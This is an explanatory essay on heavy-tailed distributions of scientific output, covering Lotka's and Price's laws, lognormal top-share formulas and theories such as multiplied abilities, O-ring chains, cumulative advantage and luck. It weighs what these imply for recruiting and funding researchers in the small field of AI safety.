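# Heavy-tailed distributions of individual research output and what they imply for AI safety talent

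## What heavy-tailed research output means

In most branches of science, a small share of researchers writes a large share of the papers and receives a large share of the citations. In 1926, Alfred Lotka reported that the number of authors with n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n², a pattern now called Lotka's law. A distribution is heavy-tailed when very large values are common enough that a few cases make up much of the total. Incomes, book sales and the market values of start-up companies are also heavy-tailed.

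This pattern affects funding and hiring decisions in AI safety, the work of preventing catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. If a few people produce most of the progress, a funder might spend a fixed budget on finding those people and giving them whatever they need, or on courses and fellowships that bring in hundreds of newcomers. A hiring manager with one vacancy faces a similar choice between taking a good candidate now and holding the post open for an exceptional one.

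Searching for exceptional individuals and recruiting more people overall both have supporters, sometimes in the same document. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues for seeking out very skilled people because talent is often heavy-tailed. It also calls for more people across the board and praises BlueDot Impact, whose staff of seven has run courses for more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full time in AI safety. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 forum post, leans towards searching for individuals. Its model is Praxis, an event whose organisers looked up the most successful competitive debaters of the past decade and invited them directly, with no application process. The two approaches can help each other, since a larger pool will usually contain more exceptional people. But they compete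 for money, and the term "heavy-tailed" is too loose to determine which should get the next dollar.

### Normal, lognormal and power-law distributions

A normal distribution is the familiar bell curve. Adult height within one sex comes close to it, since most people are near the average and heights far from it are rare. About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the average. About one in 44 is more than two standard deviations above it, only about one in 740 is more than three above, and nobody is ten times as tall as the median person.

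In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, so each standard deviation above the middle of that curve multiplies the value by the same factor. If a researcher one standard deviation above the middle produces three times the median, a researcher two above produces nine times the median, and one three above produces 27 times.

In a power law, the frequency of a value x is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power. If that power is −3, doubling x always divides the frequency by eight, whether from 10 papers to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Far out in a lognormal tail, each doubling divides the frequency by a larger number than the last, so sufficiently extreme values are more common under a power law.

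Mathematicians usually reserve "heavy-tailed" for distributions whose tails fall more slowly than any exponential curve, which includes lognormals and power laws. This definition depends on what happens as values grow without limit, but the output of any research career is limited. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a 2021 literature review by Daniel and Todd, describes a hypothetical distribution whose tail becomes heavy only above 10 to the power 100. A distribution of income in dollars could meet the definition this way, but no one's income would ever be large enough to show it. Conversely, any distribution with a ceiling fails the definition, however unequal it is below the ceiling.

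It is also hard to tell from data whether output follows a lognormal or a power law. In 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, a summary of the same review, Todd writes that many papers get the statistics wrong and that lognormals, if anything, tend to fit better. Often several types of distribution fit about equally well.

### Top share as the measure

A more useful question is how heavy the tail is over the range that matters. The simplest answer is a top share: the fraction of the total that comes from the top 1%, or the top 10%, of people. For a lognormal distribution there is an exact formula, which economists use for incomes. If p is the top fraction of people, its share of the total is

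Φ(σ − z)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of output. The top fraction p of a normal distribution begins z standard deviations above the mean, where z is 2.33 for the top 1% and 1.28 for the top 10%. Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ(x) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above the mean.

The formula follows from the Lorenz curve, which gives the share of a total that belongs to the bottom fraction of a population. An appendix to *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019), a paper on Japanese household incomes, gives the lognormal version, in which the bottom fraction q holds a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − σ), where Φ⁻¹ converts a fraction into a number of standard deviations. Setting q to 1 − p and subtracting the result from one gives Φ(σ − z). Weighting each person by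 their output shifts the bell curve of logarithms up by σ standard deviations without changing its shape, and the top share is the part of the shifted curve that lies beyond the old cutoff.

| σ | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% | Person at the 99th percentile, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 22% | 3 |
| 1 | 9% | 39% | 10 |
| 2 | 37% | 76% | 105 |

All of these distributions are lognormal, and all are heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense. So is a lognormal with σ = 0.1, in which the top 1% produce 1.3% of the total and a manager could ignore the tail altogether. Household incomes give a feel for the scale. In the Japanese data the best-paid fifth of working households received around 35% of the income, which corresponds to a σ a little under 0.5. (The lognormal is only an approximation even there: curves with two or three adjustable parameters fitted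 the incomes better.)

In the fields where Daniel and Todd found distributions that looked heavy-tailed, the top 1% accounted for between 4% and over 80% of the total. Under the lognormal formula, this corresponds to σ from about 0.6 to 3.2. They give a top 1% share of 3% to 3.7% for cooks, mail carriers and other less complex jobs, where a large meta-analysis had found normal distributions. The gap between the most unequal "thin-tailed" job and the least unequal "heavy-tailed" field is therefore tiny, while the top 1% shares in heavy-tailed fields differ by as much as twentyfold. Daniel and Todd describe their review as shallow and advise readers to vet any single figure before relying on it, but an error of a few points would not change that comparison.

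Top shares are also a limited measure of how heavy a tail is. A power law with exponent −3 gives the top 1% a share of 10%, close to the 9% of a lognormal with σ = 1. For the top one person in 10,000, the power law gives 1% of the total and the lognormal about 0.3%. Two distributions can therefore look similar in a data set of a few hundred people and still differ threefold in the share they assign to the rare people a funder most hopes to find.

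The top share also depends on who is in the population. Among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, which is highly selective, the top 0.5% account for more than two-thirds of the market value. Todd notes in a summary for 80,000 Hours that distributions often become more unequal among higher performers, so scientists in the top 1% differ more from one another than scientists in general do. "Researchers" can mean everyone with a doctorate, everyone who published last year, or the staff of one laboratory, and there is no reason to expect the same top share in each group.

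### Output, impact, ability and marginal value

Arguments about exceptional researchers tend to conflate several quantities, including output and impact. Output is the work a person produces, such as papers, proofs, experiments or software. Impact is the difference the work makes, for which citations are a proxy. Readers who replied to Daniel and Todd objected that small differences in the work can lead to huge differences in its success. Hardly anyone buys the tenth-best economics textbook, so a slightly better one can sell far more copies, whereas a local landscaping firm doesn't need the world's best landscaper. Citations may work like textbook sales if researchers keep citing the same paper when the next best is nearly as good. Todd agreed that this happens but answered that other processes also produce heavy tails.

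Underlying ability is a person's capacity to do good research, including research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Nobody observes ability directly. 80,000 Hours points out that citations could be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability is not. Nor is the bell curve of IQ scores evidence about how research ability is distributed, because test designers scale the scores to fit that curve.

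Marginal value is the extra progress a field makes because one more person joins it. This is what a funder is buying, and it can be far from the other quantities. Suppose two groups are closing in on the same result, and one publishes in March and the other in June. The March group gets most of the citations, but if its leader had chosen another career, the field would have had the result three months later. The leader's marginal value in this case was those three months. Citations can also understate marginal value, since a researcher who publishes little may contribute a lot by talking colleagues out of bad projects. One reader replying to Daniel and Todd asked whether a funder should pay 1,000 times more for a scientist who gets 1,000 more citations, and thought the answer was "not obviously".

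For a hiring manager, a candidate's marginal value depends largely on the gap between the best applicant and the runner-up, and on what each would otherwise have done. The 80,000 Hours fieldbuilding guide reports that this gap is often significant in AI safety, because some jobs draw hundreds of applicants but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to receive several offers. This is plausible, but the guide doesn't measure the gap. The gap it describes also reflects the supply of qualified people as much as the shape of the tail, since training more good candidates would narrow it even if the best were no better than before.

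### Ex post and ex ante

In a lottery with a million one-dollar tickets and a single $500,000 prize, winnings are as unequal as they can be after the draw, because one ticket holds them all. Before the draw, every ticket is worth the same 50 cents, so a buyer who could inspect all million tickets and choose any of them would gain nothing by doing so.

The record of winnings is the ex post distribution, which shows how results turned out. The row of identical 50-cent tickets is the ex ante distribution, which shows how expected results differ given what was known beforehand. Nearly all data on scientists' careers are ex post, but recruiters have to choose people ex ante. If research were a pure lottery, a funder would be wasting time studying the winners' biographies, and the sensible policy would be to buy more tickets.

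Research is presumably not a pure lottery, but the shape of the distribution of realized output cannot show how far from one it is. Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis ran into the same difficulty with other competitions, including the victories of Second World War fighter pilots, research grants to American faculty and Olympic medals. In *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, they write that heavy-tailed success is common in such contests, but that it is unclear when it reflects runaway dominance and when a fair chance for skill to accumulate.

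The ex ante distribution also depends on who is predicting. A colleague who has shared an office with a candidate for three years usually expects wider differences between people than a manager who has only read a CV. Inventions offer an example of partial foresight. A Canadian programme rates inventors' ideas, and many inventors with poor ratings go ahead anyway, so the ratings can be checked against results. According to a reader of Daniel and Todd, 55% of the ideas with the highest rating succeeded commercially and none of those with the lowest did. The raters could evidently predict success to some degree, but the figures only show whether an idea succeeded, not by how much, and separating workable inventions from hopeless ones is easier than picking the one that will make a fortune.

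The headhunting proposal in *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* relies on an ex ante claim of this kind, that a proven body of work lets recruiters choose people "with high confidence they'll be good". That is reasonable for an experienced manager moving into a similar job. Applying it to a champion debater moving into AI safety also requires evidence that success in debating predicts success in AI safety, which competition results alone cannot provide.

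Daniel and Todd's best guess is that ex ante performance is moderately to extremely heavy-tailed in many complex jobs whose results can vary over several orders of magnitude. They call this debatable, and say that doing the review made them slightly less confident of it. They also argue that someone unsure whether a tail is heavy or thin should act to some extent as if it were heavy, because the heavy case dominates the average. For example, if a funder gives even odds to σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 for expected output, with the same total in both cases, the expected share of the top 1% is about 20%. That is six times the share under σ = 0.5 and a little over half the share under σ = 2. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the result depends heavily on the odds, which have to come from evidence.

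### AI safety as a small and unsettled field

AI safety research includes working out what computations happen inside an AI model (interpretability), training models to pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment), and testing models for dangerous abilities. Many people who work on AI safety do policy or organisational work instead. 80,000 Hours, counting both groups, estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* puts the 2026 figure at between 1,100 and a few thousand, fewer than the World Health Organization employs. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) thought that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

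The estimates differ mainly over who counts. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers at AI conferences, found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Most papers have several authors, and many of the roughly 1,000 full-time workers do no technical research, so a good part of that output probably comes from people the headcounts leave out. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support the field, expect fellowships to train around 2,000 new AI safety researchers in 2026.

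In a field of 1,100 people, the top 1% is eleven people. If output followed a lognormal distribution, those eleven would produce about a tenth of the total with σ = 1 and more than a third with σ = 2. In a group this small, though, one exceptionally productive researcher could change that share substantially.

Working out which eleven is harder than it would be in chemistry, because AI safety researchers often describe their field as preparadigmatic. The idea comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn described mature sciences as working under a paradigm, an achievement that a community accepts as its model and that supplies its problems, methods and standards for a good solution. Most scientists then spend their careers solving the puzzles the paradigm leaves open, which Kuhn called normal science. Before a field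 has its first paradigm, rival schools start from their own first principles and choose their own phenomena to explain. One of Kuhn's examples was the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when almost every important experimenter had a different view of what electricity was. They didn't agree on which facts mattered, so they collected facts almost at random until Benjamin Franklin's work gave them a theory that most could share.

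AI safety fits the description in part. Some researchers study the mathematics of idealised agents and others run experiments on current models, and members of each group can doubt that the other's work bears on the real danger. They agree more on methods. *Whose Safety?* found that safety papers rely on benchmarks and on the internals of models, and rarely on evidence from people or deployed systems. But researchers can share a benchmark and still disagree about whether a higher score on it makes anyone safer. Two well-informed judges could therefore agree that a handful of people had done most of the valuable work in AI safety, but name different people.

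## Theories of why research output is so unequal

Even if judges agree on who the top researchers are, a funder still needs to know why those people produced so much, because a great record predicts future output better if it came from rare ability than if it came from early luck. Economists, sociologists and mathematicians have described at least five mechanisms that can produce a heavy-tailed distribution of output, and some of them work even when all researchers are equally able.

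### Multiplied abilities

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, counted the publications of staff at several research laboratories and found that a lognormal distribution fitted them fairly well. He suggested in 1957 that this is because finishing a paper takes many abilities at once. A researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper to a journal, and persist with the changes the journal asks for. If output is proportional to the product of these eight abilities, someone 50% better at each produces 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. If the abilities were added instead, the same person would produce only 50% more.

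Multiplying many independent abilities together gives output a roughly lognormal distribution, because the logarithm of output is then the sum of the logarithms of the abilities, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. If n independent abilities each have a standard deviation of s on the logarithmic scale, the logarithm of output has a standard deviation, σ, of s√n. Suppose that one standard deviation on any of Shockley's eight abilities makes a researcher 50% more productive. Then s is 0.41 and σ is about 1.15. The top 1% of researchers would produce 12% of the total, and roughly one in 430 would produce at least 26 times the median.

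How heavy a tail comes from multiplying abilities together depends on how much each ability varies. Two ordinary traits, such as intelligence and effort, are not enough, although people sometimes argue that they are. If both follow a bell curve with the mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 used for IQ scores, the top 1% of people account for only about 1.6% of the total output. Eight independent traits of this kind raise the figure to about 3%, which is no more than Daniel and Todd reported for cooks and mail carriers.

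Shockley's account can survive this objection in two ways. The abilities may be correlated, so that people who choose good problems also tend to write well. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of the eight IQ-like traits, the top 1% produce about 6% of the output. Alternatively, some abilities may vary far more than IQ scores do, though there is no agreed scale for measuring how much better one person is than another at thinking of problems. So multiplication can explain a heavy tail, but a list of the abilities that research requires isn't enough to work out how heavy the tail is.

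### Chains of steps that must all succeed

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned in the cold. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) presents an economic model of work in which one failed step can similarly ruin the whole product. Each worker's skill, q, is the expected fraction of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's step. A q of 0.95 could mean a 95% chance of doing the step perfectly and a 5% chance of ruining the product. The product's expected value is proportional to all the q's multiplied together.

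Over 20 steps, a 95% success rate per step gives a 36% chance that the whole project succeeds, and a 90% rate gives 12%. A difference of five percentage points per step therefore makes success about three times as likely. Kremer notes that even symmetrically distributed skill produces output with a long upper tail.

Much research has this structure. A flaw in the data, the code or the statistics can make an experiment worthless however well its authors carried out the rest. Extra staff do not solve the problem, since the model rules out replacing one good worker with two mediocre ones within a chain. (An organisation can still run several chains side by side.)

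The same arithmetic applies when a different person does each step, but each person's record then depends mostly on their teammates. If one team has 20 people who each succeed 95% of the time and another has 20 who each succeed 90% of the time, the teams succeed 35.8% and 12.2% of the time. Swapping one member between them lowers the strong team's rate to 34.0% and raises the weak team's to 12.8%. The person who joins the weak team has a record about three times as good as their new colleagues' but improves the team's success rate by only about a twentieth. The swap also lowers the two teams' combined success, which is why Kremer concludes that competition will sort workers of similar skill into the same firms. In a field sorted this way, people's records differ much more than their abilities.

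If a team can inspect the work after each stage and discard failures, a late mistake wastes more work than an early one, so the most skilled people should work near the end. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who left the canvas and most of a figure to assistants and painted the face and hands himself.

The model also limits how far ahead anyone can get, because no one can succeed more than 100% of the time. Someone who never failed at any of the 20 steps would complete only 2.8 times as many projects as someone with a 95% success rate per step. The best researchers can be far ahead of the typical one only if the typical one fails at nearly every project. At 80% per step, a project succeeds about once in 87 attempts, so someone who never failed would complete about 87 times as many. Long chains should therefore produce the widest gaps on the hardest problems.

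### Cumulative advantage

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert K. Merton described how famous scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for similar work. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "For unto every one that hath shall be given". Recognition brings better posts, equipment, students and colleagues, which help a scientist do more work that earns recognition. This process is called cumulative advantage. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* attributes its possible beginnings to a good performance that results from ability or chance.

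In a simple model, two equally able researchers start with one success each. Each researcher's chance of getting the next success equals their share of the successes so far, so whoever gets the next one has a two-thirds chance of getting the one after that. In the long run, every division of the successes is equally likely, so one researcher ends up with more than 90% of the total a fifth of the time. The division changes little once the numbers are large, so an observer who arrived late would see one researcher outperforming the other year after year.

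Derek de Solla Price, a physicist and historian of science, worked out the distribution for a whole population in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). In Price's process, a success raises the chance of further success but a failure carries no penalty, since it simply leaves the count where it was. The result has one free parameter and is close to a power law. Suppose that half of all new papers come from first-time authors, and that the other half go to existing authors in proportion to how many they have already written. The share of authors with exactly n papers then settles at

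4 / (n(n + 1)(n + 2))

In the model, two-thirds of authors have a single paper. Just under 1% have 14 or more, and that group wrote 13% of all the papers. For large n, the share of authors with n papers falls in proportion to 1/n³. As first-time authors account for a smaller share of new papers, the pattern approaches the 1/n² of Lotka's law. No author in the model is better than any other, and the most prolific are mainly those who started early and had some early luck.

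There is evidence that something like this happens in real careers, though most of it has other possible explanations. Merton cites two joint papers that the biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby published back to back in 1966, alternating the order of their names. The paper with Lewontin's name first, which reported the results, received about 525 citations. The paper with Hubby's first, which described the method, received about 310. Both men attributed the gap to Lewontin's existing reputation among the population geneticists who read the papers. But readers may also have had more use for the results than for the method.

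Evidence on whether inequality grows over scientists' careers is mixed. Paul Allison and John Stewart found that publications and citations were both more unequal among older scientists than younger ones in a sample of about 2,000 Americans. In a later study, Allison followed groups of chemists and biochemists over time and found that inequality grew in publications but not in citations. Even a clear increase in inequality would be ambiguous, because differences in how fast people learn would also make their output more unequal.

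Early selection can also make its mistakes hard to detect. Of 30 physicists who published little early in their careers, only five later became highly productive. Early output may be a good sign of ability, but universities may also have given slow starters less time, equipment and access to good colleagues, and so produced the result they expected. Merton points out that we only know of the late bloomers who eventually succeeded.

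Cumulative advantage can work through attention or through resources, and the two have different consequences for a funder. If it works only through attention, a famous researcher gets the credit for work that would have been just as good under another name. If it works through resources, the famous researcher's laboratory does produce more, but other capable people would have done about as well with the same laboratory.

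### The superstar effect

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 how small differences in quality can lead to enormous differences in reward. His explanation depends on two conditions. First, one person's work must be able to reach the whole market at little extra cost per user, as a recording or a textbook can. Second, users must be unable to make up for lower quality with higher quantity, just as a patient can't replace one good operation with two mediocre ones.

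Suppose two teams each publish a method for cleaning experimental data, and 1,000 laboratories need one. The better method saves each laboratory 101 hours, and the other saves 100. Both are free, so every laboratory uses the better one. Its inventors receive 1,000 citations, and the other team receives none. If the inventors had done something else, the laboratories would have used the other method and each saved one hour less.

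That makes 1,000 hours in all, which is about half a year of one person's work. The inventors' marginal value is tiny beside the 101,000 hours that their method appears to save, but it could still justify a salary for several months. Small improvements deserve more money when the work reaches more people. (The same reasoning may explain part of the pay of AI researchers, since a slightly better model can serve millions of users.)

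However, concentrated rewards do not prove that differences in quality are small. *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (Perri, 2012) argues that a few sellers can take most of a market's earnings without the conditions in Rosen's model, and that in such cases small differences in quality may not cause the large differences in earnings. A researcher with 1,000 citations might be 1% better than the runner-up or several times better, and the citation count would be much the same.

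### Luck among equals

*One look at the rating of scientific publications and corresponding toy-model* (Klebanov, 2017) models output without differences in ability. Every manuscript has the same probability of rejection, q, and an author publishes as many papers as are accepted before the first rejection. The probability of exactly k papers is therefore q(1 − q)ᵏ. If q is 10%, the median author has six papers, while the luckiest 1% have 44 or more each and wrote about 6% of all papers.

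Citations add a much heavier tail. In Klebanov's model, a paper that has just received its kth citation has a probability of p/k of never receiving another, so the more citations it has, the more likely it is to be cited again. The justification is that scientists often copy references from other papers without reading the works they cite. This is cumulative advantage for papers instead of people. If p is one half, half of all cited papers stop at one citation, but about one in 18 passes 100 and one in 56 passes 1,000. Klebanov concludes that treating highly cited scientists as an elite is like counting lottery winners as successful businessmen.

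Taken literally, the citation model predicts too many highly cited papers. Merton reports that among 19 million articles from 1961 to 1980, 58% of those cited at all had a single citation, and 0.3% of the articles had more than 100. If p is set to 0.58 to match the first figure, the model predicts that about 3% of cited papers have more than 100 citations, several times too many. Klebanov accepts that a version with an upper limit on citations would be more realistic. The exact fit matters less than the model's demonstration that great inequality can arise without differences in ability.

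Klebanov also looked at publication counts in a few university departments. In the probability and statistics department of Charles University in Prague, the 22 people listed had between 1 and 278 papers, and four of them had written two-thirds of the total. The counts below 50 fitted the equal-chances formula reasonably well, but the four largest stood out. Klebanov's possible reasons include high qualification and experience, differences between journals, and changes in the field over a long career, but a single department's list isn't enough to choose among them.

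### Why the shape cannot identify the cause

A funder who saw only the top researchers' share of output could not tell a population with large differences in ability from one with none. In one worked example above, eight abilities that vary widely between people gave the top 1% about 12% of all output. In another, cumulative advantage among identical people gave just under 1% of authors about 13% of all papers. The other mechanisms can also be adjusted to fit such shares, since nobody knows the true number of steps in a project, the gap in quality between two papers, or the odds of a lucky result.

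Klebanov compared an "Equality" model, in which all scientists have the same prospects, with an "Elite" model, in which some are more productive. A test can tell the two apart if the chance of rejection in the Equality model is fixed. But if that chance varies at random for reasons unrelated to the scientist, the models have the same mathematical form, and we can't determine which is right by collecting more data on how many papers scientists publish.

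A simple example is two fields of 100 researchers each. In the first, the same ten people write ten papers every year and the other 90 write one each. In the second, everybody has a 10% chance each year of writing ten papers and otherwise writes one. After one year, both fields have about ten people with ten papers. The difference shows in the second year, when all ten leaders in the first field write ten papers again, but on average only one leader in the second field does.

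Some management researchers are more hopeful that the shape of a distribution can reveal the mechanism behind it. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley take a power law as a sign of rare, unpredictable jumps in output, and a lognormal as a sign that past output feeds back into future output. They link an exponential tail, which falls faster than either, to some people adding to their output in larger steady increments than others. In 229 samples covering about 625,000 people, from film directors and athletes to grocery checkers, they found that an exponential tail was probably the best description of 75% of the samples.

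Joo and colleagues' finding about shapes is useful because it suggests that the most extreme tails are less common than earlier work had claimed, but their inference from shape to mechanism is much weaker. They associate feedback with the lognormal, yet Shockley's multiplied abilities give a lognormal without feedback, and Price's cumulative advantage gives a power law through feedback. Publication counts in Klebanov's luck model follow the whole-number version of an exponential distribution, so equal people with unequal luck would also produce the pattern Joo and colleagues found most often. They allow that several mechanisms may operate at once and look only for the dominant one, but a shape that fits several mechanisms cannot show which of them dominates.

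Records that follow the same people over time can separate lasting differences from luck, as in the two fields of 100, but they can't separate ability from cumulative advantage, because a researcher with a head start also keeps producing more. Separating those two requires observing what happens when a researcher gains recognition by chance, or when a leader dies or leaves for reasons unrelated to the work.

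The mechanisms also act together. For example, a talented researcher may get a lucky first result, join a strong team because of it, and then publish a widely used method. The table treats each mechanism as if it worked alone. In the table, "selection" means choosing people by their past results or apparent ability.

| Mechanism | Will past leaders lead again? | Does losing one cost the field much? | Does selection pay? |
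|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied abilities | Yes, while the work calls for the same abilities | Yes, roughly the gap between the leader's output and a replacement's | Yes, if judges can recognise the abilities beforehand |
| Chains of steps | Yes, while their colleagues are equally reliable | A lot if nobody else can do that step, otherwise little | Yes, especially for whole teams and for posts in strong teams |
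| Cumulative advantage | Yes, while they keep their reputation and resources | Little in the long run, since others can take over the resources | Little for the field, though the chosen people will look successful |
| Superstar effect | Yes, until someone slightly better appears | The gap in quality to the next best, multiplied by the number of users | Yes, when the work reaches many people and the gap is wide enough to detect |
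| Luck among equals | No more often than anyone else | No more than losing an average researcher | No; the money is better spent on more attempts |

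## What counts of papers and citations show

Counts of papers and citations can show how large the differences in output are, but not what mechanism produces them. Such counts exist for millions of scientists and go back a century. The results depend a good deal on who counts as a scientist and on how credit for a joint paper is divided among its coauthors.

### Lotka's law

Lotka (1926), in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, counted how often each name appeared in two indexes. The first was the index to *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916, which covered nearly all current work in chemistry. Lotka used the 6,891 names beginning with A or B, leaving out companies. For physics, he used the name index of Felix Auerbach's *Geschichtstafeln der Physik*, which lists only the outstanding contributions from the whole history of physics up to 1900. That index had 1,325 names.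 He credited each joint paper only to its senior author.

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line whose steepness is the exponent. Lotka fitted a line to each set of points and got 1.888 for chemistry and 2.021 for physics, both close to the exponent of 2 in the 1/n² rule. He found it remarkable that a list of nearly everything and a list of highlights agreed so well. He also warned that the form of such a distribution throws "little or no light" on what produces it.

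Under the rule, the share of authors with exactly n papers is c/n², where c is chosen so that the shares add up to one. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, so c is 6/π². About 61% of authors therefore have one paper, 15% have two and 7% have three. In Lotka's data, 57.9% of authors in chemistry and 59.2% in physics had a single entry.

Calculating shares of papers requires assuming a maximum number of papers per author. If the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n², the number of papers they write together is proportional to n × 1/n², or 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. With a maximum of 100 papers, the average author has 3.2, the 6% of authors with ten or more write about 45% of the total, and the top 1% write about 19%. With a maximum of 1,000, the top 1% write 38%, although the share of authors with a single paper hardly changes. A good fit among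 ordinary authors is therefore weak evidence about how much the most prolific authors write.

Lotka's chemists resemble the version with a ceiling of 100. About 7% of them had ten or more entries, and they held about 45% of the total. But the fit is poor among the most prolific. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, note that Lotka fitted his lines only up to 30 entries in chemistry and 17 in physics, because the numbers beyond that fluctuated too much. This excluded the top 1% of chemists, 71 people who held 17% of the entries. Bensman and Smolinsky add that statisticians now consider a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes an unreliable test for a power law.

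Lotka's table shows fewer very productive people than his inverse-square rule implies, although he wrote in a footnote that there were somewhat more. The rule implies that about 42 of the 6,891 chemists would have more than 100 entries, but only four did. It implies that 46 of the physicists would have more than 17 contributions, but only 16 did.

The most prolific of the four chemists was Emil Abderhalden, a Swiss biochemist with 346 entries in ten years, or one every ten or eleven days. This count, the largest in the data, reflected the work of a laboratory more than that of one person. Lotka thought in 1926 that such figures should perhaps be set apart, since they were "not the product of one person unassisted".

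### Price's square-root law

In 1963, Derek de Solla Price proposed that half of the papers in a field come from the square root of the number of authors. Business writers still quote the claim, usually to argue that ten employees out of 100 do half the work. If the claim were true, output would become more concentrated as a field grew. In a field of 10,000 authors, 100 people, or 1%, would write half the papers, and in a field of a million, 0.1% would.

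Price's claim follows from Lotka's law only if the most prolific author writes an extraordinary number of papers. Under the inverse-square rule, half of all papers come from authors with at least 0.749√M papers, where M is the number written by the most prolific author. For the number of these authors to equal the square root of the total number of authors, M has to be about two-thirds of that total. With the 6,891 authors in Lotka's chemistry index, one person would need about 4,500 entries in a decade. The square root of 6,891 is 83, but the 83 most prolific chemists had 18% of the entries, and it took about 600 to reach half.

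Paul Nicholls tested the square-root claim on 50 data sets in 1988 and found that it failed. It fails on recent data too. *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies* covers 14,660 authors, with publications up to 2025. Under Price's rule, about 121 of them would have written half of the papers, but the 309 who had written at least three papers accounted for only 24%. In *Dispersion and Disparity*, a review of research on communicating climate change, the 16 authors above Price's threshold had written 5.7% of the papers.

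### Credit for joint papers

Lotka credited only the senior author of each paper, which left out junior colleagues who had never been senior author. A young chemist could have worked on ten of Abderhalden's papers and still not been counted.

Modern studies usually give every author full credit, which causes a different problem. Mingers and Leydesdorff (2015) note in *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* that the 2012 paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson had 2,932 authors. Under full credit, that paper is counted 2,932 times. In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of the Number of Papers within Scientific Journals*, Delabays and Tyloo (2022) plotted papers per author in two physics journals and found spikes where many people had almost the same total. The spikes came from ATLAS and CMS, two huge experiments at the particle physics laboratory CERN. A high total in such a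 field may mainly show that someone belonged to a productive collaboration for a long time.

Large teams also add people who publish once and never again. *MASLD and sarcopenia research (2012–2025)*, a study of publications on fatty liver disease and muscle loss, reports that researchers in this field closely follow Lotka's law with an exponent of 2. But more than 85% of them had only one paper, and an exponent of 2 implies 61%. An exponent a little over 3 would match the 85%. Team size is a likely reason for the difference, though researchers who entered the field late in the 14-year period also had little time to write a second paper.

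One remedy is fractional counting, which divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors. This keeps one very large team from dominating the totals, but it cannot show who did the work. Suppose ten scientists each write one paper alone. The next year, nine of them each write one paper again, and the tenth co-authors all nine instead of writing one alone. The tenth scientist's share of the credit rises from 10% to 50% under both full and fractional counting, while the group's output falls from ten papers to nine.

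### How unequal citations are

A typical article receives far fewer citations than the average. Per Seglen found in 1992 that the most cited half of articles received nearly 90% of the citations, and a later analysis by Albarrán and colleagues found that 9% to 10% of articles received about 44%. *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions* (2016) quotes both findings. The skew also appears within single journals. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations that its recent papers receive in a year. *The Journal Impact Factor* (2018) examined four biochemistry journals, and in each one only about 28% of papers reached that average.

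This inequality between papers doesn't carry over directly to people. Suppose 100 authors each write ten papers, and a tenth of all the papers receive 44% of the citations. If those highly cited papers are spread among the authors at random, the top tenth of authors receive only about 17% of the citations, because most people's highly cited and little-cited papers partly average out. Measuring how much scientists differ requires adding up each person's record.

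In *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014) identified about 15.2 million authors in Scopus, a large database of publications, who had published at least one item between 1996 and 2011. Only 150,608 of them, just under 1%, had published something in every one of the 16 years. This group appeared on 41.7% of all the papers, and on 87.1% of the 3,190 papers with more than 1,000 citations.

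A paper with nine occasional authors and one continuous publisher counts in full towards the 41.7%. The average totals that Ioannidis and colleagues give for each group imply that the continuous publishers held about 20% of all authorships, counting each name on each paper as one authorship. They had about 31% of the citations when every author is credited with all of a paper's citations.

The comparison group also matters. Some 58% of the authors had published in only one year, and many of these were presumably students or people who had helped with one project. Anyone who finished a doctorate in 2005 had almost no chance of qualifying as a continuous publisher. A better comparison is with the 73,145 people who missed exactly one year in the middle. They had a median of 53 papers and 712 citations, while those who missed none had a median of 94 papers and 1,536 citations. Among people with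 fewer than 50 papers, the two groups had no discernible difference in citations.

Scientists who publish every year for 16 years are likely to have secure posts, and many will be named on papers by their students and staff. Their records therefore reflect resources as well as ability.

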